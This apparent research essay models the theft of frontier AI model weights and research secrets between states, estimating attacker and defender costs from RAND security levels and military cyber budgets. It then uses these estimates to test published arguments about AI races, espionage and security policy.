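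The historical evidence is mixed on whether negotiated transfers reduce theft. East Germany's industrial espionage grew when the West tightened its embargo, as one would expect if trade and theft are substitutes. But China has demanded technology in exchange for market access since the 1980s, and Kao and Tadepalli still attribute most of the espionage attempts they collected to China. Transfers didn't end the theft, though there might have been more of it without them.

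The evidence that transfers build capacity is more direct. In a working paper summarised by the US think tank ITIF (2024), Xiao Ma and Yiran Zhang studied more than 270,000 companies in China with foreign investors between 2000 and 2015. They found that knowledge spreading from these companies increased China's stock of technology. Such knowledge can help engineers understand stolen designs, but it can also make a company capable enough to stop needing them.

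Transfers are most likely to reduce theft if they closely match what the recipient would otherwise steal, and if the owner can stop them when it discovers a theft. Yearly access to a strong model meets both conditions reasonably well, provided the owner can limit distillation. Transfers are most likely to encourage theft if they supply the one thing the recipient lacks. A state with good data centres and weak laboratories lacks training and experienced staff, so a joint venture would be the riskiest form of transfer. China's leading laboratories already have capable researchers but are short of chips, so the riskiest transfer to them would be large chip sales.

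## Estimating what attackers and defenders get for their money

Stopping theft altogether costs θv, and an owner should pay that only if its loss, L, is at least 2θv. To apply this rule, a modeller needs estimates of θ, v and L, and has to check that m is close to 1. The values used so far are illustrative. Real values are hard to find, and each plausible source is biased, though a modeller can at least partly correct for the bias.

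### Estimates from battles and basketball

Garfinkel and Skaperdas noted in 2006 that empirical estimates were lacking. Hwang has since estimated a contest success function in *Technology of military conflict, military spending, and war* (2012), using battles from seventeenth-century Europe and World War II. Hwang's formula includes the ratio and logistic forms as special cases, so fitting it to the data can show which form fits better. In an earlier version of the paper, the 315 seventeenth-century battles fitted something close to the ratio form, with m at 0.70, while m was 3.42 for 188 World War II battles.

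An army twice as strong as its opponent would win 62 percent of the time if m is 0.70 and 91 percent of the time if m is 3.42. The gap is much too large to be sampling error, but the two data sets use different measures of strength. The European data count soldiers, while the World War II data give the ratio of the two sides' combat power. A headcount leaves out much of what makes an army strong, so it understates how much strength matters and pushes m down. Historians who rate an army's power usually know whether it won, which can push m up.

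Jia and colleagues point out that researchers can't observe effort, so they use substitutes such as troop numbers, casualties or money, which miss things like morale and intelligence. Effort also responds to how the contest is going. When Jia estimated contest functions from professional basketball games, he dropped every game in which one team led by 20 points or more after the third quarter, because coaches then tend to rest their best players. He also dropped all games after 31 March, when some teams had nothing left to play for. Similarly, a thief who gets into an AI laboratory early can stop spending, and a laboratory that discovers a break-in will spend more, so the records may show high spending on protection where protection had failed.

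More data may not settle which formula is right. Jia and colleagues cite a survey which concluded that distinguishing the logistic formula from a similar one would take an unrealistic amount of data. They also say a data set is usable only if each side beats the other at least once. No confirmed theft of model weights is on record, so a literal estimate of θ would be zero, while a list of only successful thefts would make it infinite.

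Benmelech and Monteiro (2025) find in *Military Spending and War* that even sharp increases in military spending deter conflict only modestly. This fits an m below 1, where protection reduces theft gradually, better than it fits the sharp cutoff in the deterrence rule. But most of their evidence concerns wars, including civil wars, and military spending can deter through the threat of retaliation, which a locked server room doesn't provide.

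### From a budget and a success rate to θ

A modeller can work out θ from one attacker's budget, one defender's budget and the chance of success. Rearranging the ratio form gives:

θ = (q/(1 − q))^(1/m) × d/T

Suppose that $10 million of theft effort against $100 million of protection succeeds half the time. The odds of success, q/(1 − q), are then 1, so θ is 100/10, or 10. If the same effort succeeds only 20 percent of the time, the odds are 0.25, and θ is about 0.6 if m is 0.5, 2.5 if m is 1, and 5 if m is 2.

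When the odds are even, m drops out of the formula, so it is better to ask an expert how much a thief would have to spend for an even chance of success than to ask how likely the thief is to succeed on a fixed budget.

A second estimate then gives m. If a theft budget ten times larger raises the chance of success from 50 to 90 percent, the odds rise from 1 to 9, and m is log 9/log 10, or about 0.95. If it raises the chance only to 75 percent, m is about 0.48, and complete deterrence is impossible.

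Small disagreements about q lead to large disagreements about θ. If the chance of success in the first example is between 30 and 70 percent, θ is between 4.3 and 23. If the $100 million figure for protection could also be off by a factor of two in either direction, the range for θ widens to 2.1–47.

### RAND's attacker classes

*Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report from the US research organisation RAND, is the best place to start looking for budgets. It sorts operations into five classes by the people, time and money behind them. It also defines five security levels, SL1 to SL5, each meant to withstand the class with the same number.

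As an illustration, the last column of the table shows how much protection would hold the thief's chance of success to 10 percent if θ and m were both 1.

| Class | Typical operation | People and time | Budget, up to | Protection needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateur | One person, days | $1,000 | $9,000 |
| 2 | Opportunistic professional | One person, weeks | $10,000 | $90,000 |
| 3 | Crime syndicate or insider | Ten people, months | $1 million | $9 million |
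| 4 | Standard operation by a leading state agency | 100 people, a year | $10 million | $90 million |
| 5 | Top-priority operation by the most capable states | 1,000 people, years | $1 billion | $9 billion |

The budget rises a hundredfold between classes 4 and 5, so whether a state treats an AI laboratory as a routine target or a top priority matters more than a tenfold error in θ.

The model's value to the thief, v, helps to choose between classes 4 and 5. With m at 1, the thief's best spending is never more than v/4, so a $1 billion operation makes sense only if the model is worth at least $4 billion to the thief. If it is worth $400 million, the thief should spend at most $100 million, which is ten times the limit of class 4 but far below that of class 5.

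The budgets cover only the operation itself, not the tools and access that a state agency already had. Leaving these out is correct when predicting whether the agency will attack, because it doesn't have to pay for them again. But a θ calculated from such an agency's budget would be too high for a state that has to build everything from scratch.

RAND also asked experts to score 38 ways of getting at model weights from 1 to 5 for each class, by how likely a single operation was to succeed. A modeller can't use these scores directly as q. One reason is that an operation counts as a success if it is a useful step towards the weights, even if it doesn't obtain them. The assumed victim is also an average technology company with only basic security, so the scores probably overstate the danger to a well-protected laboratory. Finally, the scores include the attacker's willingness to go ahead, which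 the theft model already covers through the thief's choice of T.

A theft's chance of success can be very different from the chance of success of each step. Suppose each of three steps has an independent 50 percent chance of success. Then q is 12.5 percent if the thief needs all three steps and 87.5 percent if any one is enough. When both sides spend the same and m is 1, θ is 0.14 in the first case and 7 in the second.

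The experts agreed much less about attackers in classes 4 and 5 than about those in classes 1 to 3, so the evidence is weakest for the attackers that matter most in a contest between states.

### What the higher security levels cost

RAND describes its levels by the measures they require, so the modeller has to work out what each one costs. RAND's later *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) applies the five levels to research secrets and indicates where the cost rises steeply. The first two levels correspond to good industry practice and burden a laboratory very little. The third adds measures such as insider-threat programmes and separated networks, but probably still suits an ordinary company.

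Levels 4 and 5 would change how a laboratory works, because they include isolated facilities, government-standard vetting of staff, and limits on researchers' travel and communication. Some of these measures may be impossible without government help. Full implementation might take years, so a laboratory can't count them as part of d for its next model. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues expect the conflict with productivity to be sharper for secrets than for weights, because secrets exist in conversations and people's heads. A laboratory may therefore reasonably choose level 4 for its weights and level 2 for its secrets, so a modeller needs a separate θ and d for each.

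Lost research time could easily be the largest cost of security. Suppose a laboratory spends $5 billion a year on research, and a higher security level costs $200 million a year in buildings and staff but also slows research by 10 percent. The slowdown costs another $500 million a year, so the $200 million that appears in the accounts is less than a third of the total cost.

The *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026) sets out requirements for the highest security level. Its threat model assumes state operations with budgets of up to $1 billion, in line with RAND's class 5. It defines the level as one that "could plausibly thwart" such operations, without giving a probability. If the phrase means that the thief succeeds 10 percent of the time rather than 40 percent, the θ implied by a given cost of reaching the level is one sixth as high.

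### What states spend on hacking

Military budgets show what attackers cost, though they rarely separate attack from defence. RAND cites at least $3.7 billion for US military cyber operations in 2020, plus $2.6 billion for training. The US government's auditor, GAO, reports that the Defense Department requested $14.5 billion for cyberspace activities in fiscal year 2025, but that sum includes cybersecurity and research. Dividing one country's total by another's would therefore be almost no help in estimating θ.

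The cost per person is more useful. According to the Federation of American Scientists (FAS), the Pentagon planned to spend $1.878 billion from 2014 to 2018 on a force of about 6,100 people. That comes to $62,000 per person per year if every post was filled throughout. The force was still growing, so the real figure was higher. If half the posts were filled on average, it would be about $123,000. RAND's class 4 has 100 people working for a year on $10 million, or $100,000 per person, which is consistent with these figures.

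A newer estimate is higher. The Record's *New cyber force would cost up to $11 billion to start* reports a commission's proposal for a separate US military branch of around 30,000 people. That is up to $367,000 per person, but it is the cost of establishing the branch, not an annual cost. Testing a model with values from $60,000 to $370,000 per person-year covers a sixfold range, which is narrow compared with the uncertainty about θ.

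Few states could afford a class 5 operation. RAND cites allegations that North Korea spends $400 million to $800 million a year on cyber operations, so a $1 billion operation would take more than a full year's budget. The United States could pay for hundreds of class 4 operations from its 2020 budget, so a lack of skilled people is more likely than a lack of money to limit a large state at that level.

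### How AI changes the price of attack and defence

Any estimate of θ goes out of date as AI improves. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) finds more evidence that criminals and state-associated groups use AI in real cyberattacks. *The Adversarial Discount* argues that a shortage of skilled people used to limit several stages of an attack, and that attackers can now expand those stages by buying computing power.

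AI also helps defenders. Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues (2026) report in *The Oracle's Gambit* that Mozilla used Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to find and fix 271 flaws in Firefox before the model's public release. But the UK AI Security Institute found that the same model was the first to complete a simulated multi-stage network break-in from start to finish. The time needed to turn a published fix into a working attack has also fallen from days or weeks to hours.

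In Landolt and colleagues' model, giving both sides the same AI doesn't help the defender and can leave it worse off. The defender has to find a flaw, repair it, test the repair and wait for users to install it, while the attacker only needs an attack that works. The defender gains if it gets the new AI before the attacker does.

A frontier laboratory should do better than the average defender in this model. It has its newest AI model before anyone else, and it can update its servers without waiting for millions of people to install the update. But it still depends on software from other companies, and it loses its head start if a thief takes the new AI model early.

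The effect on θ depends on how much each side's costs fall. Suppose, with invented numbers, that skilled labour makes up 80 percent of an attacker's costs and 30 percent of a defender's, and that AI makes that labour 90 percent cheaper. The same attack then costs 28 percent of what it did, and the same defence costs 73 percent. θ rises by a factor of 0.73/0.28, or about 2.6, even though AI has made labour cheaper by the same percentage for both sides.

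### The thief's gain and the owner's loss

Estimates of v usually start with the time and computing power that a theft saves. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues report that better methods halved the computing power needed to reach a fixed level of performance about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. A state that stole methods seven months ahead of its own could therefore do with $1 billion of computing power what would otherwise take about $1.8 billion. If it would otherwise have bought the extra computing power, v is roughly $800 million.

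This estimate of v is too high to the extent that the better methods are in published papers, which no one needs to steal, and too low if the state wants the technology for military reasons and can't buy the extra computing power at any price. A modeller should try values from a quarter to four times the central estimate.

Kao and Tadepalli found that victims' revenue fell by roughly 40 percent, which is a reasonable upper estimate for the commercial part of L. Victims' own claims are less reliable, because a company seeking damages in court or protection from its government gains by naming a large sum, and its research spending is the easiest one to name. Suppose a laboratory spent $5 billion on a model that would have earned $8 billion, and a stolen copy takes 20 percent of those earnings. The laboratory has lost $1.6 billion but might report a loss of $5 billion.

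Some victims have the opposite incentive, since a listed company may want to reassure its investors. The harm to national security has no market price, so it is better to keep it as a separate number and show the results for several values than to include it in a total.

### Biases in the record of thefts

Known thefts are a biased sample of attempts. Suppose that thieves make 100 attempts and 20 succeed. If victims notice half of the failures but only a tenth of the successes, they know of 40 failures and 2 successes, and they will estimate a success rate of about 5 percent instead of 20. News reports can have the opposite bias. If half of the successes become public but only 5 percent of the failures do, the public knows of 10 successes and 4 failures, which suggests a success rate of about 71 percent.

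A modeller can correct for this by multiplying the observed odds by the detection rate for failures and dividing by the detection rate for successes. For the victims, the observed odds are 2/40, or 0.05. Multiplying by 0.5/0.1 gives odds of 0.25, which correspond to the true 20 percent. The correction is only as accurate as the two detection rates, which are guesses.

The absence of any confirmed theft of weights is only limited evidence that q, the chance that an attempt succeeds, is low, because some thefts may never become public. If thieves had made ten serious, independent attempts and every success would have become public, a q above 26 percent would be hard to believe, because it would imply less than a 5 percent chance of seeing no theft. If only half of the successes would have become public, q could be as high as 52 percent. If only one in ten would have, the absence of confirmed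 thefts sets no upper limit on q.

Recorded spending is just as hard to interpret. RAND points out that organisations that invest heavily in security, including US intelligence agencies, Google and Microsoft, have suffered severe breaches. It also mentions a $180 device that can give an attacker full control of a computer. *Security*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, notes that developers sometimes still keep weights on researchers' laptops. If a laboratory spends $500 million on its data centre but leaves a copy of the weights on a laptop, $500 million is the wrong value for d. A better value is the least a laboratory could spend to get the level of security that an independent audit finds.

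### Asking experts

With so little data, most values of θ will come from expert judgement. RAND interviewed experts, showed them provisional scores, revised the scores after their comments, and held workshops where they could argue in person. It then rounded the results to a rough centre of opinion. That is sensible for a checklist of security measures, but a modeller also needs to know how far the experts disagreed, which the rounded scores don't show.

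Averaging experts' estimates of θ can produce a policy that none of them would support. In the earlier example, the state has L at $10 billion and v at $4 billion. Suppose one expert puts θ at 0.1, which makes full deterrence possible for $0.4 billion. Another puts it at 10, which means the state should spend about $0.6 billion and accept an 88 percent chance of theft. The geometric mean of their estimates is 1, which means the state should spend $4 billion.

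A state that thinks each expert is equally likely to be right should spend $0.4 billion. That stops theft if the optimist is right and wastes little if the pessimist is. Its expected total cost is $4.9 billion, compared with $7.4 billion if it bases its spending on the average of the experts' estimates of θ. The modeller should therefore calculate the costs under each estimate and average the costs instead of the estimates.

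Landolt and colleagues took their estimates of AI's abilities from a panel of language models instead of people, using a version of the Delphi method, in which panel members revise their estimates over several rounds after seeing the others' answers. This is cheap and easy to repeat whenever a new model comes out. But language models are trained on much the same text, so agreement among ten of them is weaker evidence than agreement among ten people with separate experience of break-ins.

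Paid break-in tests are a better source than either. The laboratory sets the testers' budget and records every attempt, so it knows T and sees the failures as well as the successes. The testers can't bribe or threaten employees as a foreign intelligence service might, so estimates of θ from these tests will be too low.

### A procedure

The ranges below are judgements for a first calculation, not published estimates. Filling in the rows in order makes sense because θ depends on how the modeller has measured protection.

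| Number | Where to get it | Range to try | Likely bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price of protection | Audited security level, priced to include lost research time | Half to three times the recorded cost | Too low, because accounts leave out slower research |
| θ | Break-in tests, or the theft budget that experts think gives even odds | 0.1 to 10 | Tests too low, scores against weakly protected companies too high |
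| m | A second estimate at a different budget | 0.5 to 2 | Too low if the measure of effort is poor |
| v | Months and computing power saved | A quarter to four times the central value | Too high if the methods are public, too low if the purpose is military |
| L | Losses after comparable thefts, with public harm listed separately | A quarter to four times the central value | Victims' claims usually too high |

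### Which number decides the result

The sensitivity table starts from the same state, with θ at 1, m at 1, v at $4 billion and L at $10 billion. The state moves first, and its best choice is to spend $4 billion and stop all theft. Each row changes one number and keeps the others fixed. The price of protection is what the state pays for each dollar's worth of effective protection.

The last column shows how much the state would gain on average from learning the exact value before it sets its budget, if the low, central and high values are equally likely.

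| Number | Range | Best spending and chance of theft at the low end | At the high end | Full deterrence pays if it is | Value of knowing it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| θ | 0.1 to 10 | $0.4 billion, 0% | $0.6 billion, 88% | At most 1.25 | $0.87 billion |
| v | $1 billion to $16 billion | $1 billion, 0% | $1.6 billion, 69% | At most $5 billion | $0.63 billion |
| L | $2.5 billion to $40 billion | $0.4 billion, 69% | $4 billion, 0% | At least $8 billion | $0.63 billion |
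| m | 0.5 to 2 | $1.3 billion, 37% | $2 billion, 0% | At least 1 | $0.35 billion |
| Price of protection | $0.50 to $3 | $2 billion, 0% | $2.1 billion, 58% | At most $1.25 | $0.31 billion |

Attacker effectiveness, θ, determines the outcome. The state should spend well under $1 billion at both ends of θ's range, but theft never happens at the low end and nearly always succeeds at the high end. Reporting only the recommended budget would hide this difference.

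θ matters most because it is the least certain number. In the deterrence rule it always appears multiplied by v, so v would matter just as much if it were equally uncertain. In the central case, L is only 1.25 times the minimum for full deterrence, so raising θ, v or the price of protection by more than a quarter is enough to make full deterrence a bad investment.

Less intuitively, a higher m, which makes the contest more decisive, makes deterrence cheaper here. This is because when m is 2, a small theft budget achieves almost nothing, and a large one is unprofitable once spending on protection reaches $2 billion.

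The potential gain of $0.87 billion from knowing θ would justify a lot of testing. Ten break-in tests, each with the $10 million budget of RAND's class 4, would cost $100 million. If the tests were independent and five succeeded, the true success rate would probably lie between 19 and 81 percent. With m at 1, that would reduce the uncertainty about θ from a factor of 100 to about 19.

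## Testing published arguments about AI theft

Most published arguments about AI theft contain no equations, so their assumptions can be hard to see. Five questions help to identify them.

1. Does the thief copy the technology or take it away?
2. Whose loss does the argument count: the laboratory's, its country's or the world's?
3. Does the thief respond to security? As *Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security* points out, a technically possible attack may still not be worth pursuing.
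4. Can the thief use what it steals, and soon enough to matter?
5. Does the conclusion survive if θ, the attacker's effectiveness, is ten times higher or lower? A conclusion that needs a precise value is weak.

### Theft or war

In *The Manhattan Trap*, Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman argue that a US race to build artificial superintelligence would be self-defeating. They accept race supporters' assumptions that the first state to build superintelligence would gain a decisive military advantage and that states act rationally to survive. Rivals may keep pace if their spies can steal the technology. Otherwise, they may attack the project before it succeeds, because its success would threaten their nuclear deterrent.

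This treats theft as either possible or impossible, but q can lie anywhere in between. Let D be the rival's loss if the leader alone has the technology, p the chance that an attack would stop the project, and W what the attack would cost the rival, including retaliation. If the rival has to decide before it knows whether its spies will succeed, attacking pays when:

p(1 − q)D > W

The leader keeps its lead in peace only if theft fails and the rival doesn't attack. The chance of both is at most W/(pD). With invented values of 100 for D, 50 percent for p and 20 for W, the maximum is 40 percent. With the same values, security that cut q, the chance that theft succeeds, from 70 to 50 percent would make the rival switch from spying to attacking.

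The maximum depends on the cost of war, not on θ, so the argument still holds if θ changes tenfold. If W were 45, the leader could have a 90 percent chance of keeping its lead in peace.

Two contributors to *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025) make arguments that bear on these values. James Fearon doubts that advanced AI would allow a reliable first strike or a perfect defence against nuclear weapons, which suggests a lower D. Karl Mueller stresses that leaders act on what they believe, so a mistaken fear can still lead to an attack. In his framework, a state can protect its project (which lowers p), threaten retaliation (which raises W) or reassure its rival (which lowers D).

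Strict security can also raise p. Katzke and Futerman note that such security tends to concentrate development in a few places, where one attack does more damage. If p rises from 50 to 80 percent, the leader's maximum falls from 40 to 25 percent.

These arguments leave out how long a thief needs to put stolen technology to use. If superintelligence gives its first owner an immediate advantage, a copy that takes two months to get running may come too late. Rivals would then need spies inside the project throughout its development.

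Katzke and Futerman conclude that states should agree not to build superintelligence. In their illustration, each state gets a payoff of 10 if both refrain and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. (Their printed table matches this only if each cell lists the column player's payoff first.) A state then does better to refrain if it thinks there is more than an 11 percent chance that its rival will refrain too, so verification doesn't need to be close to perfect.

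If racing alone were worth 9 instead of 2, the required chance would rise to 50 percent. Better security could raise the payoff from racing alone. *Increasing model weight security might incentivize racing* argues that better security makes winning more valuable and losing worse, because the loser can no longer steal the winner's model.

### A lead that theft can erase

In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) argue that racing to build AI with human-level abilities across the board is in no state's interest. One of their reasons is that domination may require a large lead, which theft could prevent. They think current security can't stop a capable state from stealing a model, and that laboratories are unlikely to fix this within a few months.

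Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum use a payoff table to show how doubts about a lasting lead affect the incentive to race. Only the order of the numbers matters. Each state gets 3 if neither races and 1 if both do. A state that races alone initially gets 4 and its rival 0, but the doubts reduce the 4 to 3. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum say that racing is then no longer the dominant strategy. However, racing is still never worse than restraint, and it is better if the rival races. Their conclusion therefore also depends on their later argument that restraint by one state makes its rival less likely to race.

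The table leaves out half of the effect of theft, because a state that stays out of the race can steal too. Suppose that after a theft both states have the technology and each gets 2. If theft succeeds with probability q, the lone racer expects 4 − 2q and its rival 2q. When q is 50 percent, these payoffs are 3 and 1, and restraint does as well as racing whatever the rival does. When q is higher, restraint does better, so theft supports the argument more strongly than its table suggests.

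Whether it does depends on θ and on current protection. Against a hypothetical $200 million of protection, a $1 billion operation succeeds 83 percent of the time if θ is 1, 98 percent if θ is 10, and 33 percent if θ is 0.1. The argument is therefore more convincing for a race that starts now than for one that starts after years of security work.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum consider whether the thief can use what it steals, though they discuss skill more than chips. They say the thief must be skilled at running and improving the model, and that AI may supply some of that skill. This would lower k, the research a thief needs to use stolen technology.

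### Military-grade security

Arnold wants the government to treat leading AI laboratories less like pharmaceutical companies and more like private nuclear facilities. He argues that transparency rules can't stop a foreign intelligence service. In *Lock Down the Labs*, part of *Situational Awareness*, former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner argues that the United States will lose its lead unless it takes security seriously very soon. He also thinks a healthy lead would leave time to make AI safe.

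Some of the evidence for these calls concerns sabotage. Arnold cites a report by the company Gladstone AI on attacks that cost less than $20,000 and could paralyse a data centre. Such an attack deprives the owner of its computing power, so the payoffs for copying don't apply.

Security can also use up the lead it protects by slowing research. Brundage, in *Why I'm Not a Security Doomer*, notes that restricting access to weights makes it harder for some employees to contribute, and that dividing up information leaves fewer people to spot problems. *Implications of the ai security gap* predicts that security strong enough to withstand a state would slow both safety and capabilities research a lot.

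To compare the two effects, suppose the leader is seven months ahead and a successful theft cuts the lead to two months. Assume also that theft succeeds 80 percent of the time now and 20 percent under strict security, which slows research for one year. The table shows the expected lead in months, with the thief's spending held fixed.

| θ | No new security | Strict security, research 10% slower | Strict security, research 20% slower |
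|---|---|---|---|
| A tenth of the central value | 5.6 | 5.7 | 4.5 |
| Central value | 3.0 | 5.0 | 4.1 |
| Ten times the central value | 2.1 | 3.1 | 2.7 |

Strict security lengthens the expected lead in five of the six cases and shortens it in the sixth, where attackers are weak and research slows by 20 percent. The length of the slowdown also matters. At the central value of θ, a 10 percent slowdown that lasts three years leaves an expected lead of 3.1 months, hardly more than with no new security.

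These figures also assume that strict security is available immediately. In her May 2025 talk *Security*, Lisa Thiergart describes a task force of about 40 people that aims to give US laboratories the option of RAND's highest security level within three years.

Securing the weights does not stop a rival from catching up through distillation or its own research. Brundage thinks it is hard to prevent distillation without making the product less useful. *Agreements Have a Clock* finds that a follower erases a lead faster when it depends little on knowledge diffusing from the leader. The case for military-grade security is therefore strongest against a rival that could use stolen weights but would struggle to build an equivalent model itself.

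### Theft against secrecy

Another argument draws on Soviet espionage against the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs. Physicists such as Klaus Fuchs and Ted Hall passed on American designs, and the first Soviet bomb, tested in 1949, copied one of them. According to *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023), spying probably sped up the Soviet programme by a year or two.

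On this view, AI espionage makes a catastrophe more likely because it narrows the leader's margin and makes rivals more hostile. But the secrecy meant to prevent it can also stop outsiders from noticing that an AI system is unsafe, and strict vetting can cause a careful laboratory to lose some of its best researchers. The argument therefore supports preventing espionage, but only when the benefits outweigh these risks.

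In this argument, the loss from theft is the added danger to the world. Soviet espionage did not take away the Americans' bombs, and a national advantage matters here only if it changes the risk of catastrophe. Someone who wants the United States to win could accept every fact in the argument and still want more secrecy.

The Soviet Union could use the nuclear secrets it stole because it had excellent physicists and was willing to pay for a huge industrial effort. It would probably have built a bomb without them within a few more years. Stolen AI research secrets resemble those nuclear secrets more than stolen model weights do, so a thief with the weights may benefit sooner than the nuclear precedent suggests.

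Suppose, with invented numbers, that a theft adds 2 percentage points to the chance of a catastrophe and that, at the central value of θ, secrecy cuts q from 60 to 30 percent. Secrecy then removes 0.6 points of risk. If θ is ten times higher, secrecy cuts q only from 94 to 81 percent and removes 0.25 points. If θ is ten times lower, it cuts q from 13 to 4 percent and removes 0.18 points. If secrecy itself adds 0.3 points of risk, it lowers total risk only at the central value of these three.

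The calculation does not distinguish between kinds of secrecy. A laboratory can hide its methods and still let outsiders test how capable and safe its models are. The calculation also leaves out arms control. Katzke and Futerman cite research by Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, who find that arms control agreements are rare mainly because monitoring that would prove compliance can also reveal military secrets.

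The assumption that a narrower lead is more dangerous also needs checking, and two formal models of technology races give different answers.

### A race with no theft

Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022), in *Safety Not Guaranteed*, model two states that compete to deploy a powerful technology. Each state has one of three levels of knowledge and a fixed chance of moving up a level each period. A state can deploy early and risk a disaster that harms both, or wait until it understands the technology better. Enmity, e, measures how bad losing the race is, on a scale where a disaster is 1.

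A close race can be safer than one with a clear leader. If enmity is high and the laggard's technology has a reasonable chance of working, the laggard gambles on deploying it early. A laggard that catches up can deploy an equally capable version more safely. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) offers some support, since participants who fell behind chose unsafe development more often. Their general attitude to risk did not significantly predict these choices.

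The model leaves out theft, and states in it can't even spend money to learn faster. In an example with invented numbers, a laggard makes a single decision while the leader waits. If the laggard deploys now, it has a 30 percent chance of winning and a 10 percent chance of causing a disaster, and otherwise it loses. If it waits, it has a 25 percent chance of catching up and then an even chance of winning safely. It deploys now if e is above 0.36.

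If the laggard also has a separate 40 percent chance of stealing the knowledge it lacks, its chance of catching up rises to 55 percent. This makes it more patient, and it gambles only if e is above 0.80, or a slightly lower threshold if it has to pay for the theft.

If both wait, the leader's chance of winning falls from 87.5 to 72.5 percent, so it has more reason to deploy before the thief catches up. Stafford and colleagues similarly expect that, in a world without secrets, a state with a temporary advantage would be tempted to take greater risks while the advantage lasts. Making theft a choice would therefore probably move some of the danger from the laggard to the leader. It could also raise the total danger if discovered thefts increase enmity.

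### A race in which spying is part of the setting

In the model by Emery-Xu and colleagues, each state starts with a fixed research capability and decides how much of it to give up for safety. The state that performs better is more likely to win, and the parameter m measures how decisive the research race is. Emery-Xu and colleagues compare races in which states know no state's capability, only their own, or every state's. Espionage could be one reason states know every state's capability, but no state in the model chooses to spy or spends resources on it.

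In the paper's model, knowing the rival's capability makes the race safer unless the race is very decisive. In one example, this changes when m, the measure of decisiveness, is 6. States compete less when they discover a wide gap in capability, but cut back on safety when they discover a narrow one.

Spying on a rival's progress changes only what a state knows, but stealing the rival's technology also changes the state's capability, which the model holds fixed. In the extreme case where the better performer always wins, if both capabilities are public, the leader's chance of avoiding a disaster is the gap between them divided by enmity, up to a maximum of 1. With enmity at 0.9 and a gap of 0.6, the risk of disaster is 33 percent. A theft that halves the gap raises the risk to 67 percent.

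The theft also lowers the laggard's own expected payoff from 0.07 to 0.03, on a scale where winning safely is worth 1, because the laggard still loses and the leader now takes more risks. If the leader could see the theft, the laggard would refuse the stolen technology even for free. If the laggard could hide the theft, the leader would keep its old level of safety. The laggard could then win with up to a 37 percent chance of avoiding disaster, for a payoff of about 0.37.

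A model in which theft is a choice can't take what each side knows as given, because thieves would try to hide what they had stolen and leaders would have to guess whether they were still ahead. Emery-Xu and colleagues suggest modelling spying and voluntary disclosure as choices in future work.

The two models give different results for narrow gaps because they treat safety differently. In Stafford and colleagues' model, a state that learns more can deploy the same capability more safely, and it can wait. In the other model, every gain in safety reduces performance, and the race happens only once. The first model better fits the theft of methods for controlling AI, while the second better fits the theft of a technique that only makes AI more capable.

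Spying on a rival's progress may help states restrain themselves. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), rivals can observe a company's internal capabilities only after a delay. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* cites a 2026 result by Fudenberg and Koh that hidden capabilities make it harder for two companies to keep to a slower pace. A spy who reported that a rival was keeping to the slower pace could therefore make an agreement more stable without stealing any technology.
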